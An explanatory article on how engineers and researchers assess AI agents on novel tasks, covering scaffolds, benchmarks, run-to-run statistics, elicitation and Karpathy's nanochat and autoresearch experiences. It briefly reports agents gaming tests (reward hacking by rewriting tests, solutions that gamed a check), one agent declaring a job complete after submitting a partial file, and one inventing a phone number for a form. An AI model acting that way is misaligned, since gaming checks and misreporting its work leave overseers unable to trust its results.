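# Where AI agents still fail on novel tasks: what engineers and researchers report

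## Agents, scaffolds and what makes a task novel

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. An AI agent is a language model placed in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing again. During 2025 and 2026, engineers and researchers gave agents long and unfamiliar jobs and published accounts of the results, which were mixed. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues survey ten of these accounts in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. In one, an agent wrote a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. In another, an agent running a small office shop lost nearly all its revenue, partly by giving excessive discounts.

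This disagreement is partly about the agents and partly about what words mean. "Novel" in particular covers tasks that have little in common, and is hard to define without first looking at how an agent works.

### One task through the loop

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a small program that lists them in the wrong sequence, with an order from 10 March before one from 2 March. An engineer asks an agent to fix the listing. The program comes with tests, which are short pieces of code that run it and compare its output with the correct output.

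The model produces only text, so the software around it, called the scaffold, opens files and runs tests. The scaffold first sends the model one long text containing standing instructions, the engineer's request and a description of the available tools, such as searching files, editing a file or running a command. The model replies with a tool call, a line in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a search for the word "sort". The scaffold runs the search, adds the matching lines to the end of the text and sends the whole text to the model again.

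The next tool call opens the file that holds the sorting function. The function compares dates as strings, and the character "1" comes before "2". The model replies with an edit that converts each entry into a calendar date before comparing it, then calls the tool that runs the tests. One test fails because an order in the file has no date, which crashes the conversion. With the error message in the text, the model writes a second edit that puts undated orders at the bottom of the list. The tests pass. The model writes a closing message with no tool call, which the scaffold treats as the end of the job.

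The agent's first edit was wrong, but the run succeeded because the model received the error in a form it could use. Much of an agent's competence depends on this kind of feedback, and the scaffold determines which feedback reaches the model. A result therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, which some developers call a "harness". *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model of that name, reports that tasks on a web-browsing test finished 1.9 times faster than before, and attributes the gain to the new model combined with an updated harness. The figure does not show how much each contributed.

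Every pass through the loop adds text, and a model can take into account only a limited amount at once, called its context window. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 a window of one million tokens, but an agent working for days will fill even that. The system then usually performs compaction, which means it summarises the earlier text and continues from the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can lose details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. To address this, in September 2026 it added an experimental feature to its coding tool, Codex, that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes across windows and search earlier windows. An agent that repeats a failed repair on its third day may therefore have lost the record of the first attempt, rather than been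 unable to understand it.

### Checks, benchmarks and time horizons

The shop's listing is a verifiable task, meaning that an automatic check can determine whether the agent succeeded. The check may be a test suite, a numerical score or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a task must be precisely specified and automatically verifiable to be included in a benchmark. One exception is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, which was designed for human experts to grade, although developers commonly report a version graded by another language model.

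Verifiability matters both while an agent is working and when its model is being trained. During a run, the agent can try something, see it fail and try again. Before the run, developers can use the same kind of check in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Kapoor and colleagues argue that anything precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for, and they note that Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also a training platform. But an agent could pass the shop's tests without fixing anything by rewriting them to accept the wrong sequence, which researchers call reward hacking.

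METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR collects human completion times for a set of tasks, runs the model on the same set, and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks grow longer. In a simple notation the curve is

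p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, p(t) the model's chance of success, h the 50% horizon and b a number for how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × 4^(−1/b), so with b = 1 a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of only one hour. The hours are human hours throughout. An agent may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, and a four-hour horizon does not measure how long the agent can keep working. The measure also rests on tasks that somebody defined in advance, which matters for any attempt to extend it to unfamiliar work.

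### Three senses of novelty

A task is novel for an agent when the agent cannot solve it by reproducing a known solution. The task may be novel because the instance is new. For example, thousands of programs sort records by date, but nobody may have written or repaired a particular shop's program before. Much ordinary programming is novel only in this way.

A task can also be novel because its conventions are unusual. The field is familiar, but the local rules depart from common practice, as in a company with its own programming language or a project whose maintainers forbid a technique that most public code relies on. The model's training distribution, the range of material and tasks developers trained it on, includes plenty about the field but little or nothing about these rules. The model's habits can do harm here because the usual solution is wrong.

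A task can also be novel to people as well as to the model, because nobody knows the answer. Such tasks are not necessarily very hard. Experts have tried and failed to answer some open questions, but others remain open because nobody has spent a week on them.

Of the three kinds of novelty, an unknown answer is the easiest for outsiders to establish, though a forgotten paper may still contain the solution. Whether an instance or a convention is new to a model depends on the model's training data, which outsiders can seldom inspect. Kapoor and colleagues warn that even when a benchmark's test questions stay hidden, a model may have trained on published tasks that closely resemble them. Engineers who call a task novel are therefore often estimating.

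### Sorting in six versions

Each sense of novelty leaves open whether an automatic check exists. Sorting provides an example of every combination.

The shop's order list is a new instance with a check. Suppose the owner then asks the agent to sort customer complaints, with those that most need attention at the top. The code is no harder to write, but the owner hasn't said whether the largest sum, the angriest customer or the longest wait should come first, and no test can check the sorting until somebody decides. The task is open-ended because working out what counts as success is part of the work. The order list had a small version of the same problem. Its tests required only that the program not crash on an undated order, so the agent guessed that such orders belonged at the bottom.

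Unusual conventions are easier for an agent to follow when a tool reports violations. For example, the date sort might have to run on an industrial controller that counts days from the manufacturer's own starting date and whose compiler rejects any program that requests extra memory while running. Many standard sorting routines break the memory rule, but an agent that tries one gets an error message and can look for another method. The agent gets no such message if only the maintainers know the rules. They might want sorting done in one part of the program and regret never deleting an old helper function. Code that uses the helper would pass every test, and the mistake would be noticed only when a maintainer read the change. Similarly, according to Kapoor and colleagues, project maintainers would reject many of the agent solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software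 repairs.

In the version with an unknown answer and a check, the agent must find a sorting network that sorts 16 inputs with fewer comparisons than any published one. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which looks at two positions and swaps their contents if they are out of order. The zero-one principle guarantees that a network sorts everything correctly if it sorts every sequence of zeros and ones. With 16 inputs there are 2^16, or 65,536, such sequences, so a laptop can try them all in a moment. In the version without a check, the agent must invent a way of measuring how disordered real data files are that is useful enough for other researchers to adopt. No program can grade that, because the verdict depends on those researchers and may take years.

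An agent working on the record-breaking network can discard a million bad candidates with little computation, while the agent sorting complaints learns nothing about its choice until the owner looks at the list. The network gives faster feedback even though it sounds like one of the hardest of these six and the complaint list sounds easy. It is still hard to find a good network, because the space of possible networks is enormous and the check rejects a bad candidate without showing where a better one lies. The check also becomes much slower for larger networks, because each additional input doubles the number of sequences. At a billion sequences a second, the same procedure for 64 inputs would run for more than 580 years. Knowing that an agent failed at a novel task is a poor basis for predicting the next failure unless one also knows what was new and whether the agent could find out that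 it was wrong.

### Who reports, and in what form

A practitioner here is someone who has run an agent on a task and examined what it did. Commentators who argue only from published scores don't qualify, however good their arguments. Practitioners include independent programmers, academics, staff of evaluation organisations, and engineers at companies that build or sell agents. Those company engineers often have the largest budgets and the earliest access, but they also have a commercial interest in the outcome.

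The shortest reports are blog notes. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) tested two new models on their release day with his own prompt, which asked for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. He compared 12 drawings from four models at three effort settings. The GPT-6.2 Astra drawing cost about 12 cents at the lowest setting and 89 cents at the highest, so readers need the effort setting as well as the model's full name to know what was tested. Longer accounts describe a single large build or an attempt to hand over one's own job. For example, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave agents three of his work tasks.

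Kapoor and colleagues arrange the more formal evaluation methods in order of increasing richness and labour. The list starts with question-and-answer tests, followed by open-ended chat and then agent benchmarks that record only whether the agent completed the task. It continues with agent benchmarks with log analysis, in which researchers read the record of the agent's actions to learn how it succeeded or failed. It ends with what they call an open-world evaluation, a long, realistic task that researchers run once or a few times and judge mainly by close reading, with human help permitted when the agent meets an incidental obstacle. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and took it through Apple's review. The agent lost track of where the correct credentials were stored and invented a telephone number for a form. These were its only two errors, and a test suite for the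 app would have caught neither. Such detailed study produces a sample of one, which limits what anyone can infer from it.

### Models and dates

Reports also age quickly. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper article, counts 44 models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released in 2026 up to 18 November. The table below gives release dates for the models that matter most for dating practitioners' reports. The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and its platform notes, and the dates for OpenAI's July to October releases come from OpenAI. For earlier OpenAI models, Amar Ujala gives only the month. GPT-5.2 is listed under the month in which Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, ran hundreds of agents on it, so it was released no later than that. The Google and Alibaba entries follow TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*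 (2026), a roundup of the vendors' announcements.

Anthropic says Fable and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Mythos is available only to approved users. Astra is the most capable model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes Sol and Luna as faster and cheaper. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5, and restored it on 1 July. A model's release date doesn't show when it was tested, because some testers get a model early and others keep using an old one for months.

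| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Alibaba, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (24th) | | |
| January 2026 | | GPT-5.2 (already in use) | |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (5th), Sonnet 4.6 (17th) | GPT-5.3-Codex | |
| March 2026 | | GPT-5.4 | |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (16th) | GPT-5.5 | |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (28th) | | |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (9th), Sonnet 5 (30th) | | |
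| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (24th) | GPT-5.6 (9th) | |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1st), Opus 5.5 (22nd), Sonnet 5.5 (28th) | GPT-6 Astra (3rd), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22nd), GPT-6.1 Sol (29th) | |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 (7th) | GPT-6.1 Terra (26th) | Gemini 4 Argon |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9th) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17th) | Gemini 4 Carbon (10th), Hydrogen (12th) and Neon (18th); Qwen4-Max (16th) |

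## What one report of success or failure can establish

Many accounts of AI agents describe one agent's single attempt at a long task. Even a detailed account can leave unclear whether the agent would do the same on another attempt, or whether better instructions would have changed the outcome. Readers need to know what kind of claim the run is meant to support, and much about how the testers ran it.

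### Open-world evaluations and their limits

Kapoor and colleagues defend the study of single long attempts, and distinguish open-world evaluations from benchmarks on five dimensions. An open-world evaluation has few tasks, and each would take a person days or weeks, with many steps that depend on one another. The agent works among live users, services or platforms instead of in a sealed test environment. Evaluators read the record closely and help the agent past incidental obstacles, such as the CAPTCHA puzzles that keep automated visitors out of websites.

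No single dimension determines the classification. Kapoor and colleagues count the agent-written C compiler, even though it was built in a sealed environment, because it was one long task that involved human intervention and was judged qualitatively. They are less sure about work such as Anthropic's use of agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, where the main aim was to ship fixes. They count such work only if somebody documents the agent's role systematically and publicly.

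The researchers say open-world evaluations are mainly useful for early warning. A benchmark measures average performance on a modest budget per task, whereas an open-world evaluation is meant to show the best an agent can do with enough money and some help around incidental obstacles. They argue that abilities seen only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread, so a single success gives institutions time to prepare. After their own agent got an app through Apple's review, they told Apple four weeks before they told the public.

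The run itself cannot support the forecast that what is possible will soon be widespread. The warning is most useful where even a low success rate matters. Someone flooding an app store can submit a hundred apps and not care if most fail, but a company that needs correct accounts every month can do little with an agent that succeeds once in twenty attempts.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. Other researchers may be unable to reproduce a run exactly, and results from different groups' nominally similar evaluations may not be comparable. The method cannot rank agents, because two runs of one agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved by itself. The record of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, and people and software may both miss something that matters in it. Judging an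 open-ended result also takes a specialist's time. An agent with web access may have looked up a solution instead of working it out, and next year it will find more solutions online.

### The arithmetic of a few runs

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of succeeding each time it attempts a task under fixed conditions, and that one run does not affect the next. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, n failures rule out any value of p that would have made them less than 5% likely. The largest value left standing solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

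p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails all n attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The same reasoning gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/n) if it succeeds on all n.

| Runs | Upper bound if all fail | Lower bound if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 29 | 10% | 90% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |

One failure rules out only success rates above 95%, and one success rules out only rates below 5%. An agent that has failed five times in a row might still have a success rate of 40%.

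The two columns mirror each other, so one success is statistically no more informative than one failure. The difference comes from the claims people make. One genuine, documented success is enough to show that an agent can do a task under the conditions of that run. One failure can't show that agents cannot do it, because that claim covers every scaffold, prompt, budget and model version, and the run tested only one combination. But one failure is enough to refute a claim that an agent always works, while one success hardly supports it.

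How much one run can establish depends on how much an agent's results vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench, using three models and two scaffolds. The score for the whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. It still varied with the model's temperature set to zero, which is meant to make a model choose the most likely next word every time.

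Those are averages over hundreds of tasks, and scores on individual tasks vary more from run to run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on professional work in real business software, reports three runs each for several models on one expense-reimbursement task. Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, so a tester who stopped after two runs would have reported that it could not do the task. Doubao scored 0.10 all three times, which the researchers attribute to a persistent fault. They may be right, but if 0.10 counts as failure, the 95% upper bound on Doubao's success rate after three failures is still 63%.

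*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists several sources of this randomness: the model's own sampling, errors in its tools, delays in the environment and ambiguity in the task description. The SaaS-Bench researchers found the widest variation on complex tasks that involve several applications, and attribute it to the number of decisions at which two runs can diverge. If so, a single run is least informative for long jobs, which are also the least practical to repeat.

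Bjarnason and colleagues recommend two further measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds half the time has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. If a test suite or proof checker can pick out a successful attempt, pass@k is close to what the user gets. Without such a check, the user has to trust whichever attempt the agent returns, so pass^k is the better guide.

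### From one task to other tasks

Repeating one task reduces uncertainty about that task only. Suppose an agent always completes half the tasks in a family and never completes the other half. A hundred runs of one task will produce either a hundred successes or a hundred failures, and either result would badly mislead anyone estimating the agent's success rate across the family. Ten runs, each on a different task, would give a much better estimate.

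In general, if researchers pick m tasks at random from a family and run each n times, the variance of their estimate of the average success rate is

B/m + W/(m × n)

where B is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. With a single task, B stays at full size however often the agent repeats it. The intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), expresses how much of the variation lies between tasks, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* uses it to quantify how consistent agents are. At a value of one, as in the imagined family, repeating a task adds nothing.

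The formula also assumes that tasks are chosen at random, and nobody chooses long projects that way. An engineer picks a compiler because it is famous, because good tests for it exist, or because it looks just barely achievable. It also isn't obvious which family a job belongs to. Success on a new instance with an automatic check is weak evidence about a project whose maintainers haven't written down its rules, even if both jobs consist of writing code.

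### Whether the testers got the best out of the model

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a trained model through prompts, tools, scaffold and budget. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which these techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. When elicitation is poor, a failed run can therefore reflect the testers' choices more than the model's ability.

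CORE-Bench, a benchmark from Princeton researchers, tests whether agents can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The researchers first ran Claude Opus 4.5 in their own standard scaffold, where it scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic then told them that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researchers got 78% with that scaffold, and that correcting grading errors raised the score to 95%. Anyone who read only the first score would have thought that the model failed at most of this work.

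The older Claude Opus 4.1 instead scored almost ten points higher in the Princeton scaffold than in Claude Code. The researchers are unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or the detailed instructions that helped weaker models may hinder stronger ones.

However, a developer's own scaffold does not guarantee a better result. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two scaffolds with METR's defaults, one of which is a very simple loop. Claude Code did not outperform the defaults for Opus 4.5, and neither did Codex for GPT-5. The simplest way to reconcile this with CORE-Bench is that a badly matched scaffold can make a model score far below its ability, while switching from one adequate scaffold to another may not raise the score.

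*ReCreate* (2026) gives another estimate of how much of a model's ability scaffolds hide. It ran one model in several scaffolds on a set of software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, while 184 were solved in at least one scaffold, and the paper describes the difference of 37 as fixable by a better scaffold. Some of that difference may be luck, since running the model several times in the same scaffold and counting every issue solved at least once would also raise the total.

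Removing the budget limit is a more direct way to test whether it caused a failure. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes 60 runs in which agents had to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable artefacts within five million tokens. The limit cut off 21 runs. When the researchers let agents continue past it, some improved substantially and others still delivered poor work. One agent submitted a partial file of answers and declared the job complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused. The two research agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) also failed without using up their computing resources, which is evidence against budget as the explanation.

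Under AISI's protocol, experimenters set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and work through the prompting techniques that might help. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dry runs for the same purpose, and ask testers to report cost alongside results so that readers can judge whether more money would have helped. For a report of failure, varying the conditions is usually more informative than repeating them, because five failures in one faulty scaffold may all come from the same bug. A failure is much harder to attribute to the test setup if it persists across three scaffolds, a clearer prompt and a tenfold budget.

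### Which attempts reach the public

The bounds in the table assume that the testers would have published their results whatever the outcome. Suppose twenty groups each try an agent once on a problem it solves 5% of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If only a successful group writes up its attempt, readers see one success in one run and don't learn about the other nineteen attempts.

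The mathematician Terence Tao regards the underreporting of failures as one of the biggest biases in judging how often AI tools succeed. He argues that people and companies have little incentive to announce that their tool made no progress on an open problem, and that announced failures spread less widely than successes. Outside mathematics, the bias may sometimes run the other way. An agent that gives away a shop's stock makes a better story than one that keeps accurate accounts, and critics of AI have as much reason to select striking failures as vendors have to select striking successes.

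Who reports a result also matters. Kapoor and colleagues note that in the evaluations they surveyed, the only account often comes from the people who ran the experiment, with little independent verification. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex ran for 25 hours and wrote 35,000 lines of code for a design tool. An OpenAI employee described how the agent planned and checked its work, but gave no substantive analysis of the finished product.

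Pre-registration is the standard remedy in medicine and psychology. Researchers state in advance what they will test and how they will judge it, so others can see if a result is missing or has been altered. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a pre-registration protocol for AI evaluations. It suits institutes with planned studies better than an engineer who tries something over a weekend. That engineer can still do the most useful part by reporting how many problems the agent attempted, how many times it tried each, and how all the attempts turned out.

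### What people contributed

In one evaluation from Kapoor and colleagues' survey, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Without human help, both agents failed and produced solutions that gamed the test. With human guidance, one of them, Claude Code, succeeded, and the trained network handled multi-step computations absent from its training. Someone who left out the guidance could fairly summarize the experiment as showing either that Claude Code can do this task or that it cannot.

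Most cases are less clear-cut. When the scaffold crashed during the app test, the researchers restarted it and classed the crash as an infrastructure fault, which they acknowledge was a judgement call. People can also help before the run starts by configuring accounts, dividing the job into stages or supplying a thorough test suite. A count of interventions leaves out all of this help, even though the help may have decided the result.

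Kapoor and colleagues ask testers to record when, why and how people stepped in, and to publish the agent's logs. Outsiders can use the logs to check whether a hint supplied the key idea, though they cannot rerun the experiment from them. A program that monitors the agent's actions during the run can flag problems that someone reading the logs later might miss.

### How long a finding lasts

An accurate report of failure can already be out of date when it appears. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had four successors in the Opus line within eight months. Reports of success stay current longer, because a later model can usually do what an earlier one did. But a success may be hard to repeat once a website has changed or a file has been removed. The Princeton researchers had to drop one CORE-Bench task because a dataset it needed was no longer online.

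In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in published research trail the best ones available. They identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and placed the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many measures of ability and puts GPT-5 at 150. For the papers they could score, the median gap to the best public model at the time of testing was 10.45 points, about a third more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

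The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave a testing date, so the researchers had to estimate most dates. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Authors careful enough to give a date may also choose newer models, or the estimated dates may run late. Gringras and Salahshoor also stress that the gap measures how far the tested model was behind the best one, not how wrong a paper's findings are. They did not rerun the experiments, and a newer model might fail in the same way.

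The wording problems they found are harder to excuse. They estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that feature was on. They propose a 13-item reporting checklist and ask journals to enforce it. The simplest remedy is to state the exact model, its settings, the scaffold and the date. The best is to keep the task and rerun it on each new model, changing the environment as little as possible.

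### Questions for any report

Kapoor and colleagues' first recommendation is that testers say which ability they are measuring and what would follow from success. They blame the lack of such a statement for much of the quarrel over the C compiler. Those who wanted to know whether agents could work productively for a long time on a well-specified job saw a triumph, and those who wanted a compiler fit for daily use saw one that failed some users on the simplest program. The agent's work was the same in both readings. A reader can ask of any report:

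- What exactly counted as success, and who or what decided it?
- Could the agent have found the answer online, or passed the check without doing the work?
- How many times did the agent attempt the task, and would the testers have published the opposite result?
- Which model, settings and scaffold did they use, on what date and at what cost?
- If the agent failed, what did the testers change before they gave up?
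- What did people do before and during the run, and can outsiders read the logs?
- Why did the testers choose this task, and which other tasks does it resemble?
- Has anyone tried it again with a newer model?

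## Engineers' accounts of agents on unusual code

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, released nanochat in October 2025, a small but complete version of the software behind a chatbot like ChatGPT. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code, mostly Python, train a language model and serve it through a web page. Willison noted at the time that training a model able to hold a conversation would take four hours on a rented machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs) and cost about $100. Karpathy wrote nanochat for people to learn from, so the code had to be clean and precisely arranged.

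He spent a little over a month on it and wrote much of the code by hand with autocomplete. He also tried two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and posted that they were "net unhelpful". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

### What went wrong in nanochat

Karpathy's most detailed example concerns training on several GPUs at once. A training program measures how wrong the model's predictions are and computes a gradient, which shows how to change each of the model's adjustable numbers to reduce the error. Each of the eight GPUs works through different text and gets a different gradient. They have to average the results before changing the model, or their eight copies of it would drift apart:

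g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₈) / 8

Developers using PyTorch, the library nanochat is built on, usually wrap the model in a ready-made component called Distributed Data Parallel (DDP), which synchronises the gradients automatically. Karpathy instead wrote his own synchronisation routine inside the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the model's weights. The agents kept trying to add DDP.

Adding DDP on top of Karpathy's routine would probably not have broken anything. Averaging eight gradients that already agree gives the same gradient, so the model would have trained as before, with some unnecessary communication between GPUs. The trained model would have passed a test. A reader could see the fault only by knowing that his routine existed and why he preferred it to DDP.

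Karpathy also complained that the agents added try-catch statements, which intercept an error so that a program can carry on, as if nanochat were a commercial product. He was content with the assumptions he had built into his code. The agents also used deprecated interfaces, which are older ways of calling a library that its maintainers are phasing out. He blamed all this on too much memory of how people on the internet typically write such programs, and concluded that models are "not very good at code that has never been written before".

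His examples don't fully support that conclusion. Patel pointed out that nanochat's techniques are in published papers. Karpathy replied that the models have learned them but can't fit them into his repository, which has its own style and assumptions. He also said he had learned little from the project because he already knew how to build a chatbot. Nanochat was unusual in its conventions, and no tool warned the agents when they broke one.

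Agents did help with two parts of the project: routine code that generates a report, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Karpathy was rewriting the tokenizer in Rust, a language fairly new to him, but public code contains plenty of Rust, and he had tests and a Python version that he fully understood.

An agent did succeed at one task involving nanochat's unusual code. Willison wanted to run a trained model on a Mac's CPU, but the published code was designed for Nvidia GPUs. He pointed Claude Code at the repository and let it try things until the model ran. Unlike Karpathy, who needed code he would be willing to teach from, Willison needed a script that worked, which the agent could check by running it.

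### The change in December

Fortune (2026) reported that in December, two months after the interview, Karpathy went from writing about 80% of his code himself to delegating 80% of it to agents. In March he said on the podcast No Priors that he had hardly typed a line of code since. In a February post that Willison reproduced, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks".

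New models are the obvious explanation, and the timing fits, since Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. But Karpathy's work changed at the same time. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) recalled that he was on a break with more time than usual, and that the agents' success drew him into one side project after another. A new side project has few established conventions for an agent to break. Giving the October tasks to a newer model would separate the two explanations, but he doesn't describe doing that.

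### Seven hundred changes and one score

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a system in which an agent improves the training of a small language model without supervision. In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) describes the task as 630 lines of Python, with one measure to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Karpathy also wrote instructions for the agent in a plain text file, covering what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop.

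According to VentureBeat, the agent reads the training code, forms a hypothesis (for example, that a different learning rate would help), edits the code and trains the model, typically for five minutes. It then checks the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else. One overnight run of 126 experiments reduced the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

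Karpathy then left an agent running for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, all of which also worked on larger models. Together, these changes cut the time nanochat needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some gains from autoresearch came from correcting oversights. Karpathy told Guo that an overnight run had exposed missing weight decay, which keeps a model's weights from growing too large by shrinking them towards zero during training. The run also found better values for two optimiser settings. Karpathy had trained such models for two decades and thought this one was already well tuned.

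The October failure and the March success were on the same project, but the two tasks had little in common. In March the agent got a validation loss after every change. It threw away about 97% of its ideas, and each bad one took a few minutes of computing. In October Karpathy had to read and reject each bad suggestion himself. An agent whose ideas work 3% of the time is useful when a program rejects the bad ones, but a nuisance when a person has to. Validation loss also doesn't measure whether code is clear, which was what Karpathy had cared about in October.

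The agent's unsupervised 11% improvement was smaller than the progress just before it. On 31 January, in another post that Willison reproduced, Karpathy had put the time to reach GPT-2's level at 3.04 hours, so work on nanochat had already cut the time by a third in the weeks before the two-day run. This doesn't show that people are better at this than agents, because early gains are usually easier and agents were by then typing most of Karpathy's code.

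Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of automated tuning methods that laboratories have used for years. He answered that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Running an AutoML program on the same code with the same amount of computing would be a good way to settle the argument.

### The same loop on other code

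Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, applied a variant of autoresearch to Liquid, his company's 20-year-old software for filling web-page templates with data. Willison reports that about 120 experiments made Liquid 53% faster on Lütke's benchmark and cut memory allocations by 61%. One change stored the text of the numbers 0 to 999 so the program didn't have to rebuild it each time. Willison credits much of the success to Liquid's 974 unit tests, which let the agent detect when a faster version no longer worked correctly.

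Finding this much improvement in Liquid is impressive because hundreds of people had already contributed to it. However, several of the changes replaced general-purpose tools with code that steps through text byte by byte. Such code is often harder to maintain, and the benchmark measured only speed and memory. Lütke also posted that 37 overnight experiments had improved a model trained on internal company data by 19%, but outsiders can't check that result.

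Agents can still struggle when a task has a numerical score. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI, had agents work on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. The track they entered fixes the model, its architecture and the training data. The agents were very good at trying out settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed human contestants' records to keep improving. Claude Opus repeatedly stopped working, while Codex kept going but sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings.

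Prime Intellect has a commercial interest in this kind of research, but it published the agents' notes and the logs of about 10,000 runs, so others can check its account. That account also fits the improvements Karpathy described to Guo, which were corrections to known settings.

### Few limits, and some that remained

In the March interview Karpathy came close to saying that agents have few limits left. He told Guo that failures mostly feel like a "skill issue", meaning the user gave poor instructions or set up the agent's memory badly. He had some reason for this confidence. In January he had asked an agent to find the Sonos speakers in his house. It scanned the home network, found speakers with no password, looked up how to control them and played music in his study. It went on to control his lights, heating, window shades and pool. He did not give it access to his email or calendar, mainly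 because of security and privacy concerns.

The "skill issue" explanation can excuse any failure, because someone can always imagine a better prompt. Karpathy didn't apply it to every failure. In the same interview, he said that agents still sometimes returned something "totally wrong" or got stuck in loops, and that they were poor at judging what he intended and when to ask.

Karpathy gave his most useful counterexample in April, at a conference held by the investment firm Sequoia. In a project called microGPT, he was trying to write the simplest possible program for training and running a language model, in a single Python file with no outside libraries. He repeatedly asked a model to simplify the code further, and it could not. The task resembles his work on nanochat in October, which also demanded clarity. He gave no date for the microGPT attempt, but in April he still described simplification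 as something that models can't do and that people have to handle for now. He published a transcript that a language model had tidied, so the wording may not be exactly his. Counting lines wouldn't provide a usable score for this task, because the shortest program is rarely the easiest to understand.

He also described an error in MenuGen, his app that turns a photo of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. Users sign in through Google and buy credits through Stripe, and the agent matched purchases to accounts by comparing email addresses. A customer who signs in with a private address and pays with a work address might never receive the credits. Any test that used one address for both would miss the error. Karpathy's remedy was to give each user a permanent ID, which he thought a person still had to insist on. He presented the error as a kind of mistake agents still make, but didn't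 name the model or say when it happened.

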